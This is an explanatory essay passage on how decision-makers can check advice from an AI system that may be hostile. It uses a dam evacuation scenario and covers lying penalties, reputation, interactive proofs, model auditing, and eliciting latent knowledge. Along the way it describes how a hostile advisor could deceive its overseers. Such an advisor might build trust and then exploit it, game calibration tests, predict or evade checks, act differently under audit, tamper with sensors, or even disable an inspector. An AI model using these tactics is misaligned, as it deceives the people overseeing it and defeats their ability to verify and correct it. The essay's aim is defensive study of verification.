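A 5% chance of catching a lie may still deter it if the penalty is large enough. Let g be what the advisor gains from a successful lie compared with telling the truth, c the chance of catching it and L the penalty. If an exposed lie gains nothing, lying doesn't pay when

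cL > (1 − c)g, which means L > g(1 − c)/c

If the minister checks 5% of claims (c = 5%), the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain to deter a lie. If the advisor keeps the gain even when the check catches the lie, as the company might if the evacuation had already been called off, the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain. Deterring a lie worth £10 million to the dam company would then require a penalty above £200 million, which a small company might be unable to pay. If the most the company could lose was four times the gain, and it gained nothing from an exposed lie, the minister would have to check more than 20% of claims. The checking rate should therefore rise with what the advisor stands to gain.

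If a detector catches half of all lies, a penalty slightly larger than the value of a conviction to the prosecutor would make him honest, and the judge would be right in every case. But if the penalty applied only to false statements, the prosecutor could avoid it by saying "guilty or innocent", which is always true and tells the judge nothing.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, assumes that larger lies bring the advisor larger penalties, which need not come from a court. Advisors with low values to report reveal them through what they say, while those with high values give reports that are hard to tell apart. An advisor that wants to exaggerate the dam's condition would therefore reveal a poor condition but make it hard to distinguish between better ones.

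When the advisor is an AI system, the company bears the fine, and the fine changes the advice only if the company changes the system.

### Telling the truth until it matters

The most natural penalty for lying is a loss of trust, and so of influence over later decisions. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models someone deciding whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. An advisor becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and the need to earn credibility this way can keep people honest without a binding contract. Sobel also describes when an advisor gains by sacrificing that credibility. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarise this literature as usually showing that advisors build trust early and then exploit it, which destroys the trust.

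Suppose the minister gets advice on a small matter today and a large one tomorrow, and follows the advice on the large matter only if she is at least 50% sure that the system is honest. Before deciding on the large matter, she learns whether today's advice was true. If a hostile system lies today, it gains a little but loses its influence over the large matter.

If the decision-maker starts out 70% confident that the advisor is honest, a hostile advisor does best to tell the truth today. An honest advisor would also tell the truth, so an accurate answer doesn't change her confidence. Tomorrow she is still 70% confident, so she follows the advice and has a 30% chance of being deceived on the decision that matters.

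If her trust starts at 30%, a hostile system can't win her over by always telling the truth on the small matter, because a correct answer would leave her trust at 30%. Instead, it tells the truth with probability 3/7 and lies otherwise. A correct answer then raises her trust to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7), which is 50%. This is the same calculation as the prosecutor's, with honesty in place of guilt. Her suspicion helps her somewhat, because it leads most hostile systems to reveal themselves while little is at stake.

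A good record on small matters is stronger evidence of honesty if the system couldn't tell which of its answers were going to matter.

Concern for reputation can also make good advice worse. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) considers an advisor who wants exactly what the decision-maker wants but fears seeming biased. An honest system that found the dam safe might recommend evacuation anyway, because a biased system would report "safe". Morris shows that if the advisor cares enough about its reputation, its advice conveys no information.

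### Passing a test without knowing anything

Instead of checking single claims, the minister could test the system's forecasts over time. A common test is *calibration*, which requires, for example, that it rain on about 30% of the days when a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test in the long run, whatever the weather does.

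The method relies on randomising, because a forecaster who followed a fixed rule could fail badly if it happened to rain exactly when he gave a chance below 50%. A forecaster using the method keeps a record for each number he might announce. When no number has a good record, he picks at random between two neighbouring ones, one that has been too low in the past and one that has been too high. The errors then tend to cancel, whether or not it rains.

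Changing the test doesn't necessarily help. Alvaro Sandroni's *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (2003) shows that a forecaster can pass without knowing the true probabilities if the test is finite, announced in advance, and almost always passed by someone who does know them. The proof treats testing as a game between the forecaster and nature. If the forecaster knew how nature chose its probabilities, he could pass by announcing them. The minimax theorem, a standard result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, then implies that he can randomize his forecasts so as to pass almost as reliably without that knowledge, whatever nature does. Choosing the scored days by lot makes no difference if he knows the odds of selection, because the argument uses only his overall chance of passing.

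A well-informed but hostile advisor can use calibration even more effectively to mislead people. Suppose it says that each of 100 dams has a 90% chance of holding, though it knows that 80 are certain to hold and the other 20 each have only a 50% chance. About 90 will hold, so its forecasts are calibrated, but it has badly misled anyone living below one of the 20.

These results don't apply to every test. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni showed in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008) that a test can screen out an ignorant forecaster if it also uses predictions about situations that haven't arisen yet. For example, the minister could require the advisor to state, before next week's rain, the dam's risk under each of several amounts of rainfall. Such tests need far more forecasts than people usually provide, but an AI system could supply them easily.

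The minister could also compare the advisor's forecasts with another forecaster's. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008) that if at least one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a test can identify the informed one unless the other's forecasts are nearly as good. The minister would need an informed second source, and her engineer may not be one.

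She can also stop requiring that every honest expert pass the test. If she demands that the system be right about individual dams 90% of the time, an ignorant forecaster can no longer be sure of passing, but an honest forecaster will fail when the outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

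## Can an unpredictable check hold against an advisor of unlimited ability?

Choosing the scored days at random did not fix the forecasting tests, because one day's weather can't show that a stated probability was wrong. Randomness helps much more when the questioner already knows the right answer. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the *interactive proof*, a question-and-answer procedure in which a weak *verifier* tests the claim of a powerful, untrusted *prover*. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may want the verifier to accept something false. In the simplest cases, the verifier can protect herself with only coin flips that the prover can't see.

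### Two drinks and a coin

Suppose a prover claims that two colas taste different, and the verifier can't taste any difference. The verifier goes into another room, tosses a coin, pours the first cola for heads or the second for tails, and brings back the glass. The prover tastes it and names the cola. They repeat this 20 times, with a new toss each time.

If the colas differ and the prover can taste the difference, it gets all 20 right. If they are identical, the drink is the same however the coin lands, so any answer has a 50% chance of being right. The chance of getting all 20 right is then 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. After 20 correct answers, even a verifier who began 99% sure that the colas were the same would be more than 99.9% sure that they differed. Mathew (2011) uses a similar example, in which a colour-blind person has a red apple and a green apple that are otherwise identical.

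A more capable prover has no better chance of passing off a false claim, because the glass contains nothing for it to detect. The prover's motives don't matter either. The verifier doesn't need to know the prover's rule or estimate its honesty, whereas the judge was safe from the prosecutor only because she knew his rule and could work out how much weight to give his recommendation.

She does depend on her own procedure to keep the coin flip secret. If she keeps the second cola in the fridge, the taster can tell from the temperature of the glass how the coin landed. Twenty correct answers also show only that the colas differ somehow, not which one is better. A wrong answer may only mean that the taster has a poor palate.

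### The same test for graphs

The standard mathematical example concerns graphs. A *graph* is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match the points of two 20-point graphs, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every large pair. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by writing down the renaming. Nobody knows a short written proof that works in general when they are not, but a conversation can establish it:

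1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She renames its points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph she started from.
4. She rejects the claim if the answer is wrong, and otherwise repeats the test.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the one she sends matches only one of the originals, and a prover with enough computing power can find out which. If they are isomorphic, randomly renaming the points of either original is equally likely to produce any given graph. The prover then has no information about the coin toss and can only guess, so the chance that it answers correctly in all 20 rounds and gets its false claim accepted is less than one in a million. The verifier only has to toss coins and rename points, and never has to compare the graphs.

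*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) sets out the two conditions that any interactive proof must meet. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can, with high probability, convince the verifier to accept a true claim. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does. Soundness makes these procedures relevant to an advisor that knows far more than the person it advises.

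### What random questions add

Complexity theorists measure how much a verifier gains from asking random questions by comparing the problems she can check that way with those she can check from an ordinary written proof. A problem is in the class *NP* if every true claim has a short written proof that she can check in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. The class *PSPACE* contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, played on arbitrarily large boards. A written proof seems to require an answer to every line of play the opponent might try, and the number of lines grows exponentially with the size of the board.

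Adi Shamir proved in a 1992 paper that a polynomial-time verifier who asks random questions can check every problem in PSPACE. She can't check problems outside it. *Permanent and interactive proofs*, a set of lecture notes, explains that a computer with polynomial memory could work through all the possible conversations and see whether any prover would convince her. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

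Shamir's proof builds on a method by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. Suppose a formula gives 0 or 1 for each setting of 40 on-off switches, and the prover states how many of the roughly one trillion settings give 1. There are too many for the verifier to count, so she rewrites the formula as a polynomial, an expression made of additions and multiplications. The polynomial also has a value when a switch is set to a number other than 0 (off) or 1 (on), such as 7,310.

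The prover first sends a polynomial in the first switch alone, which is supposed to give the total over the other 39. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the stated total. If the stated total is false and the check succeeds, the polynomial must be false too. She then picks a random number for the first switch and asks the prover to justify the polynomial's value there, which is a total over only 39 switches. They repeat this until every switch has a number, and then she computes the formula's value once herself.

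If no switch appears to a power higher than three, a false polynomial can agree with the true one at no more than three points. When the verifier picks from more than a trillion numbers, she is very unlikely to pick one of those points. (The arithmetic uses remainders on division by a prime number larger than the number of settings.) Over 40 rounds, the probability that she accepts a false total is below one in nine billion. The method can even show that no setting gives 1. The textbook chapter *Interactive Proofs* notes that computer scientists don't believe such claims have short written proofs.

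A prover that knew the first random number in advance could defeat this check by sending a false polynomial that gives the correct value at that number, then answering truthfully to the end. A system that expects the minister's phone call about the water level has the same advantage.

If the prover can predict every question, interaction adds nothing to a written proof. The prover can work out the whole conversation beforehand and write it down. The verifier then reads the script, confirms that each question is the one she would have asked, and reaches the same verdict as if they had talked. So the conversation can establish only what a short written proof could, which limits it to problems in NP. NP still covers many problems, and the verifier needs unpredictable questions only for claims that have no short written proof.

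### Coins can be public if they come late

The cola test fails if the prover can see the coin. But Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed in 1986 that any interactive proof with secret coins can be replaced by one with public coins, as long as the verifier tosses each coin after the prover has committed to the answers that the coin will test.

For graphs, the replacement uses counting. Renaming the points of either original graph in every possible way produces a collection of graphs, which is twice as large when the originals are not isomorphic as when they are (graphs with internal symmetries need a small adjustment). The verifier openly draws a random condition that only a small share of all graphs meet. The prover must then produce a graph from the collection that meets it, along with the renaming that shows the graph belongs there. The prover succeeds noticeably more often when the collection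 is twice as large, so enough repetitions distinguish the two cases.

The protocol for the 40 switches already works with public coins, because each random number matters only after the prover has sent its polynomial. A minister can therefore use the same kind of check even if the AI system can read her mail. She can have the system state all its sensor readings first, then openly roll a die to choose which one to ask the control room about. Seeing the roll doesn't help the system because it can no longer change its answers.

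### Why the randomness should come from a device

The minister might prefer to skip the die and pick a reading that seems random to her. People are bad at choosing randomly, as two engineers at Bell Laboratories showed in the 1950s. Their machines tried to guess which of two options a player would choose. David Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays against people, or 53.3%. It would have won about half against someone tossing a coin, and chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large over so many plays.

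Claude Shannon built a simpler version, which he described in *A Mind-Reading (?) Machine* (1953). The machine kept track of whether the player had won or lost each of the last two plays and whether he had switched between them, which gives eight situations. If he had done the same thing the last two times a situation came up, the machine bet that he would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random. An AI system with a record of someone's past decisions has much more information to predict from than Shannon's machine did.

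How much predictability weakens the test depends on how many times the verifier can repeat it. The table shows what happens in the cola test if the prover guesses each toss correctly with a fixed probability.

| Prover guesses the coin correctly | False claim survives 20 rounds | Rounds needed to get below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 |
| 60% | about 1 in 27,000 | 28 |
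| 69% | about 1 in 1,700 | 38 |
| 90% | about 1 in 8 | 132 |
| 100% | always | no number is enough |

The judge's 60% signal became worthless to her when a prosecutor could guess it correctly 69% of the time, because she had only that one weak piece of evidence in each case. The verifier can toss another coin whenever she likes, so against the same rate of guessing she needs only 18 extra rounds.

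The minister, who has time for one phone call, is closer to the judge. If the system has lied about one of 40 readings, a call about a randomly chosen reading has a 1 in 40 chance of exposing the lie, but a call that the system can predict has no chance. A real die is safer than a number generator on a computer that the system can read, because software usually computes its "random" numbers from a starting value, and anyone who learns that value can compute them too.

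### Checking claims about data

When a claim is about a graph or formula, both sides have a complete description of it, but a claim about the world usually concerns cases the verifier hasn't seen. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) extended interactive proofs to such claims in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*. In their model, a prover offers a rule for making predictions and claims that it is nearly as accurate as the best rule of its kind. The verifier can draw random cases and see how they turned out, but she wants to use far fewer than she would need to find a good rule herself.

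If the advisor claims that a rule hardly ever errs, the decision-maker can test it on a modest number of cases, however hard the rule was to find. A rule that errs 15% of the time is harder to judge, because that might be the best possible rate or a very poor one. To settle this, the advisor has to show that no better rule exists.

For simple rules, the prover can use a short certificate to show that every rule has at least a certain error rate. Suppose each rule predicts that a dam will fail if its seepage is above some cutoff. The prover points to two groups of past cases, each making up 15% of the total: dams that failed despite low seepage, and dams that held despite higher seepage than any in the first group. A cutoff below every seepage level in the second group gets that whole group wrong, and any higher cutoff gets the whole first group wrong, so every cutoff errs at least 15% of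 the time. The verifier only has to confirm the sizes of the two groups, which takes few cases.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for rules with d separate cutoffs, checking a rule takes about √d cases, while finding a good one takes about d. With 10,000 cutoffs, checking takes roughly 100 cases instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The check allows twice the smallest possible error rate, but they prove that learning to this looser standard would still take about d cases. They also construct a family of rules for which checking takes almost as many cases as learning, so the reduction depends on the problem.

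One of their protocols uses information that the prover can't see. The verifier needs answers to specific questions, but her own data consist only of random cases. She arranges her questions to the prover so that she already knows the answers to a random subset from her own data. The prover can't tell which ones, so if it lies often enough to matter, it will probably contradict something she knows, even if it has unlimited computing power. She can therefore use a small number of privately known answers to help test a much larger set.

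How much data she needs also depends on how much computation an honest prover can do. Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* that if the honest prover also has unlimited computing power, a fixed number of cases with known outcomes is enough for any family of yes-or-no rules. They take this as a sign that the model becomes trivial unless the honest prover's computing power is limited, since no real prover could do the work.

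### The verifier still needs her own samples

Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, ask what it takes to verify a rate, such as the share of cases in which a system's advice was wrong. They separate two kinds of effort that earlier research mostly combined. *Sampling* means drawing a new case at random, and *evaluating* means finding out whether the advice in that case was wrong. For dams, sampling might mean picking a dam from a register, while evaluating might require an engineer to spend a day on site.

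Suppose the dam company claims that its system is wrong about 10% of dams. The verifier wants to accept if that figure is right and reject if it is off by more than five percentage points (g = 0.05). She needs about 1/g² = 400 samples but has to evaluate only about 1/g = 20 of them. These figures leave out constants, which can be large.

The simplest version has one round. She draws 400 dams at random and sends the list to the company, which reports a verdict on each. After checking that the reported error rate matches the claim, she picks 20 of the dams at random and sends her own engineer to them. The company must deliver all its verdicts before it learns which dams she will visit. If the true error rate is 15%, the company has to hide about 20 errors among the 400 verdicts. By the same arithmetic as before, 20 visits would expose at least one hidden error about 64% of the time, and 60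 visits about 95% of the time.

The paper's proof uses more conservative constants, so its formula requires nearly 12,000 samples at this gap to guarantee at most a 10% chance of a wrong decision in either direction.

The most important result for the minister is that no amount of interaction can replace the samples. Imagine two worlds in which the true error rates are 10% and 20%. In the second, a dishonest company can answer every question exactly as an honest company would in the first, however many rounds the conversation lasts. Only the cases that the verifier draws herself differ between the two worlds, so she needs enough of them to tell 10% from 20% without the company's help. Couteau and colleagues prove that the number required grows in proportion to 1/g², however much the two sides communicate and however many cases she evaluates.

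Rates very close to 0 or 100% are an exception. If the company claims that its system is never wrong, the verifier can draw 60 cases, evaluate them all and reject the claim if she finds a single error. When the true error rate is above 5%, she will find an error at least 95% of the time.

The verifier can also save samples if artificial test cases are good enough. If both sides can run the same program to generate them, she needs to generate and evaluate only about 1/g cases herself. Couteau and colleagues suggest selecting the test set with a public lottery drawn after the company has fixed its system, since anyone able to rig the lottery would have a more profitable use for that ability. The company then evaluates the set once, and any number of auditors can check its results with little work, making further random choices of their own.

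But the result then applies only to the generated cases. If the generator's probabilities differ from reality by up to one percentage point for any type of event, the overall error rate can be off by the same amount. The error rate within a rare group, such as dams close to failing, can be off by much more. For a group that makes up 5% of the generated cases, the bound in the paper allows the error rate to be off by 50 percentage points.

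A second prover would help the verifier more than further conversation with the first, though a minister with only one advisor doesn't have this option. In *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026), the verifier consults two competing provers, at least one of them honest, to decide which of two models is more accurate. When the provers report different values for a case, she looks up the correct value for one such case and from then on believes whichever prover was right, so a single look-up can be enough.

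### When the claim does not fit the method

All these protocols need a claim precise enough for both sides to agree on what would make it false. The clearest example is a mathematical proof that a computer can check line by line. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that the classical results assume the computation has an exact mathematical definition, and that they don't carry over when the answer depends on human judgment or an outside database.

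Earlier researchers had proved that no method covers every such case. If the conclusion changes whenever a single judgment changes, the verifier has to check every judgment. Chen and colleagues show that she can rely on random checks if the conclusion is *robust*, meaning that a small share of wrong judgments can't change it. If the recommendation about the dam would stay the same with up to 5% of a thousand readings wrong, she can learn a good deal from a few dozen random checks, but if it depends on one gauge beside a crack, she has to check that gauge. Some of their protocols are secure against a prover of unlimited ability, but the ones that need the least work from the verifier are secure only against a prover with limited computing power.

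Chen and colleagues argue that asking several people and taking the majority view can often make judgments robust. This helps when mistakes differ from person to person, but people who share a misconception will give the same wrong answer.

The two sides must also score cases in nearly the same way. Couteau and colleagues allow the company's scorer and the verifier's to disagree completely on a share ρ of cases and by at most γ on the rest, where scores run from 0 to 1. The average disagreement is then at most

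κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ

and their protocol works only if g is greater than 2κ. For yes-or-no verdicts and a gap of 0.05, the scorers must disagree on fewer than 2.5% of cases. Even a permitted disagreement is expensive, because what counts is the part of the gap that remains, g − 2κ. If the scorers disagree on 2% of dams, that remainder is 0.01, and the verifier needs about 10,000 samples and 500 evaluations instead of 400 and 20, constants aside. The protocol can't confirm that the disagreement is as small as the two sides assume. Two engineers who inspect a worn dam could easily differ more often than this.

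A verified error rate also applies to only one version of the system, so the company needs a new check after each update. Current models sometimes detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in an audit than in use. Even without these problems, the rate is an average over many cases, and a system with a verified error rate of 10% could make all its errors on the dams where the company has most to lose.

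Training the verifier can avoid the need for exact definitions. Hammond and Adam-Day study AI verifiers that learn from examples how to question a stronger AI, for instance about whether code does what its user asked for. They distinguish a verifier that is usually right from one that a prover can rarely fool, whatever the input. Developers normally train for the first, but a hostile advisor will look for the inputs on which the verifier fails.

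None of these methods can be applied to most strategic advice. When a leader asks how people abroad would react to a military raid, there is no population of similar raids to sample from and no agreed way to score the answer beforehand. The minister asking about evacuation can have the system commit to a list of readings and then check some of them at random. But concluding from those readings that people can stay requires a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, which random checks can't test.

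## Can the decision-maker end up worse off than with no advisor?

When no check fits the question, the minister can still ignore the AI system's advice. The judge and the depositor always had that option, so neither ended up worse off than she would have been without an advisor. The proof of this guarantee relies on conditions that an AI advisor may well break.

### Why ignoring the advice guarantees a minimum

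Suppose the decision-maker has a private signal s, and would choose action a if she had nothing else to go on. She then hears the advice m and chooses whatever is best given both. Since she could still choose a,

expected payoff of her best action given s and m ≥ expected payoff of a given s and m

This inequality holds for every piece of advice she might hear. Averaged over all the advice, the right-hand side is the expected payoff of action a given s alone, which is what she would get without an advisor, and the left-hand side is what she gets with one. The same is true for every signal, so on average she does at least as well with the advisor as without. The proof still works if the advice depends on her signal, so the guarantee also covers omniscient persuasion.

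The guarantee does not cover individual cases. The judge with no signal of her own is right in 70 cases out of 100 with or without the prosecutor, but his advice changes her errors from acquitting 30 guilty people to convicting 30 innocent ones.

To find her best action, the decision-maker has to know the advisor's rule and update her beliefs correctly. The advisor must also not have altered her signal, or the action she would choose from that signal alone would not be the one she would have chosen with no advisor. If she ignored every recommendation, she would need only an unaltered signal to do as well as with no advisor, but she would gain nothing from an honest one.

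### When she does not know the rule

The judge convicts when the prosecutor recommends it because she believes that he recommends convicting only 3/7 of innocent defendants. If he actually recommended convicting all of them, she would convict everyone and be right in 30 cases instead of 70. She might notice, because he would recommend conviction in all 100 cases rather than the 60 she expects. But a prosecutor who wanted her to fail could still recommend exactly 60 convictions, all of innocent people. She would then acquit all 30 guilty defendants and be right in only 10 cases.

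*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies an AI that may be hostile in this way. A hospital is considering a risky treatment that 40% of its patients need. It gains 1 for each patient it treats who needs the treatment, loses 1 for each it treats who doesn't, and gets 0 for each it leaves untreated. Without advice, it should treat nobody and get 0, because treating everyone would give an average of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 per patient.

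The hospital then gives the AI one more fact about each patient, which divides the patients into two groups, one with 40% of them and the other with 60%. Only the AI knows how the fact relates to the treatment. It reports what share of each group needs treating, and the hospital treats any group in which the reported share is at least half.

Suppose that everyone in the smaller group needs the treatment and nobody in the larger group does. An honest AI reports this, and the hospital gets a payoff of 0.4. A hostile AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs the treatment and two-thirds of the larger group do. Since 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, this report fits the one figure the hospital can check. The hospital treats the larger group, where nobody needs treatment, and gets −0.6.

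Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to limit how many patients the AI can influence. If the extra fact separates only 19% of patients from the rest, the AI can get those 19% treated but not the other 81%. To get the 81% treated, it would have to claim that at least half of them, or 40.5% of all patients, need treatment, which contradicts the hospital's records.

| Share of patients the AI can single out | Best case | Worst case |
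|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Just under 20% | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 20% | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| 30% | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| 40% | +0.4 | −0.6 |

The table follows the paper's general formulas rather than one of its worked examples, which implies −0.7 at 30%. That figure can't be right, because at most 60% of patients can be treated wrongly. At 20%, the AI becomes able to mislead the hospital about the larger group, so the worst case suddenly doubles.

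Staying just under 20% cuts the possible loss from 0.6 to 0.2, but halves what the hospital can gain from an honest AI. If the hospital weights the two cases by their probabilities, it should accept the full risk when the chance that the AI is hostile is below one third. Between one third and one half, it should stay just under 20%. Above one half, it should prevent the AI from affecting its payoff, which then stays at the unaided level.

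The hospital's own data limit the damage too. Suppose its records show that 70% of younger patients and 10% of older ones need the treatment, with equal numbers of each. Overall, 40% of patients still need it, but the hospital can now treat the younger patients without any advice, for a payoff of 0.2. By the same formulas, an honest AI could raise this to 0.4, and a hostile one could lower it only to 0. The most the hospital can lose by trusting the AI has therefore fallen from 0.6 to 0.2.

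The limit allows the least advice where advice would be most useful. In a group where 65% of patients need treatment, the hospital can safely let the AI single out just under 30%. Where 52% need it, the limit is just under 4%, because when the odds are nearly even, a small lie about the remaining patients is enough to change how the hospital treats them. The limit also requires many cases, so it can't help a minister deciding about one dam, but it can apply when a ministry ranks thousands of dams for inspection.

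Fudenberg and Liang also assume that the hospital can't test the AI's claim about who needs treatment before acting on it. If it could examine even five random patients from the larger group, it would probably detect the lie. If two-thirds of the group really needed treatment, there would be only about a 1 in 240 chance that none of the five did.

### When she counts one source twice

An honest advisor can also leave the decision-maker worse off if she weighs its advice wrongly. For example, if she starts from even odds, two agreeing reports that are each right 80% of the time justify 94% confidence if their errors are independent, but only 80% if one report is a copy of the other.

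This difference can change the minister's decision. As before, failing to evacuate when the dam is unsafe is nine times as bad as evacuating for nothing, so she should evacuate if the chance of danger is above 10%. The system reports that the dam is safe, and her own staff reach the same conclusion in a memo. If the two reports are independent, the chance of danger is about 6%, and people can stay. If her staff took their conclusion from the system, the chance is still 20%, and she should evacuate.

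Suppose there are 100 such dams, 50 of them dangerous, and each needless evacuation counts as a loss of 1 and each failure to evacuate when the dam is dangerous as a loss of 9. With no advice, she evacuates every valley and loses 50. If she wrongly treats the memo as independent, she lets people stay below the 50 dams that are safe according to both sources. Ten of those dams are dangerous, which gives a loss of 90, and she also evacuates 10 valleys needlessly. Even though nobody lied to her, her total loss is 100, twice what it would have been without an advisor.

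Even occasional copying can change the decision. If the memo repeats the system's conclusion in one case in four and is otherwise independent, the chance of danger is still 10.5% after two reassuring reports.

A minister's papers can easily overlap like this. One aide drafts a memo with an AI assistant, another searches the web and reads a summary that the same assistant wrote, and a third uses it to shorten a long technical annex. The minister receives three documents from three people, but they may all contain the same error.

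The evidence on how far AI sources overlap is indirect. For instance, the eight chest X-ray algorithms shared 42 false alarms. Overlap is also a problem when AI grades AI. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) used one version of Anthropic's Claude to write training articles and a related version to grade the results. They warn that the grader may have favoured text resembling its own model family's output.

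A personal assistant may seem more independent than it is. Liu and Sinchaisri extend their model to a decision-maker who believes that her assistant has private information about her situation. She gives its answer more weight, whether or not her belief is true. If the minister's assistant has her calendar and mail but its answer about the dam comes from the company's website, her extra trust is misplaced.

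None of these findings shows how much a minister's own memos rely on the same tools and observations. Her staff could find out by recording the tool used for each memo and the observation behind each claim. If three memos depend on one sensor reading, she should count them as one reading.

### When the advisor can alter the evidence

If an aide asks the dam company's system to summarise the engineer's report, the system controls how the findings reach the minister. It can then mislead her even if she ignores its recommendation, because she takes the summary to be her own evidence.

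Suppose the prosecutor can secretly make the judge's signal, which is normally right 75% of the time, point to guilt in every case. She convicts everyone, and is right in 30 cases out of 100 instead of 75. If she knew about the tampering, she would ignore the signal, acquit everyone and be right in 70. That is still five fewer than before, because she has lost the evidence the signal gave her.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an extreme version of this problem. In its example, an AI system runs the locks, sensors and machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. The owner can watch through a camera, but the system's plans are too complicated for the owner to follow. So part of the system, the *predictor*, predicts what the camera would show after each possible plan. The system then carries out a plan whose predicted picture people would approve.

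People would approve of a picture of a diamond on its pedestal. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or puts a false image in front of the camera, produces the same picture as a plan that stops the thief.

The owner could install more cameras and have them watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but may fail against a sufficiently capable system, and they consider it dangerous to depend on outguessing the system meant to protect the diamond. They count a person who visits the vault and writes a report as one more sensor, and the minister's engineer plays the same role. In the worst case they consider, the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself.

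### Two reporters that pass the same test

Christiano and colleagues would prefer to ask the system what happened. To predict what a tampered-with camera will show, the predictor must somehow account for the tampering in its calculations. The owner could therefore train another part, the *reporter*, to read those calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People would train it on simple cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it keeps answering truthfully in cases they can't follow.

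At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A *direct translator* turns the predictor's calculations into an answer about the diamond. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the picture. Both are right whenever people can tell what happened. They differ only when tampering is too subtle for people to detect, and those are the cases for which the owner needs a reporter. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

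Christiano and colleagues test each proposed solution by looking for one plausible situation in which it would fail. The obvious proposal is to improve the training data by having a trusted person operate the vault, play tricks that other people would miss, and label the cases truthfully. This catches a reporter that merely imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that reasons as well as anyone could using human concepts, because that reporter recognizes every trick a person could devise. It would still fail to report an attack that exploited a physical effect nobody understood.

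AI assistants could help people learn more science, so that they could label harder cases. But training a system to predict something may take far fewer resources than training one that can explain it to people, so human understanding could still fall behind. People could instead adopt the best predictive model, but they might not recognise anything in it as a diamond.

Other proposals try to make dishonesty harder for the reporter. One penalises slow answers, because simulating a person's reasoning should take longer than looking up a fact the predictor has already computed. Christiano and colleagues think this has some promise, but the training cases might be too easy for the difference to matter. Another rewards a reporter that can answer from the early stages of the predictor's calculation, before the predictor has computed the final picture. This fails if a thief disables the camera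 first and decides later whether to steal the diamond. What people will believe about the diamond is then settled before its actual fate, so the reporter can answer earliest by reporting that belief.

The Alignment Research Center invited further proposals in early 2022 and received 197 entries, 32 of which won prizes. *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to the main families of ideas. One prizewinning idea was to penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the situation barely changes. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames. A direct translator gives much the same answer about the last two attempts, but a human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". However, it is hard to measure how much the situation has changed. If the predictor stores its conclusions as sentences, adding the word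 "not" barely changes the text but reverses the meaning.

### Where the problem stands in 2026

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress on eliciting latent knowledge within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. The clearest recent result helps explain why it is hard. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an honest answer as the one most probable according to the system's own model of the world. They prove that if the human or automated evaluators make mistakes that the system can learn to predict, a fully capable system will end up giving the answers the evaluators would approve, whether or not those answers are honest.

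The risk remains even if every evaluation during training is correct. If the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside the training set, and training doesn't distinguish between systems that perform equally well, training may still produce a system that imitates the evaluator. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often. It also assumes that people and the system divide the world into the same variables, so it doesn't cover cases where the system's model has no variable for the diamond.

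Their weather example shows that an outside check helps directly only with what it measures. A system answers questions using a weather station whose wind gauge has jammed at zero. If training compares its answers with readings from a different station, a capable system stops relying on the jammed gauge. Neither station measures sunshine, so training can't directly reward a correct answer about it. Similarly, an independent water gauge would help the minister train or test the system on water levels but not on seepage.

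The theorem applies only to training based on behaviour alone, so it does not rule out methods that examine how the system reaches its answers. Other researchers hope to change how training generalises. Harris and colleagues add a description of the evaluator to each training example, so that the system learns to connect its behaviour with the evaluator's weaknesses. In use, the system receives a description of a strict evaluator that did not appear in training.

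In one experiment, a small language model judged whether a user's one-digit sum was correct, and its training often rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. With ordinary training, it accepted 48% of the wrong answers. With the new method, it accepted 22% on average across nine training runs, but only six of those runs worked well and the other three failed. In another experiment, on politically slanted training data, the method raised a score for even-handedness from 50% to 65%, but the model had scored 82% before any of this training. Neither experiment involved altered evidence.

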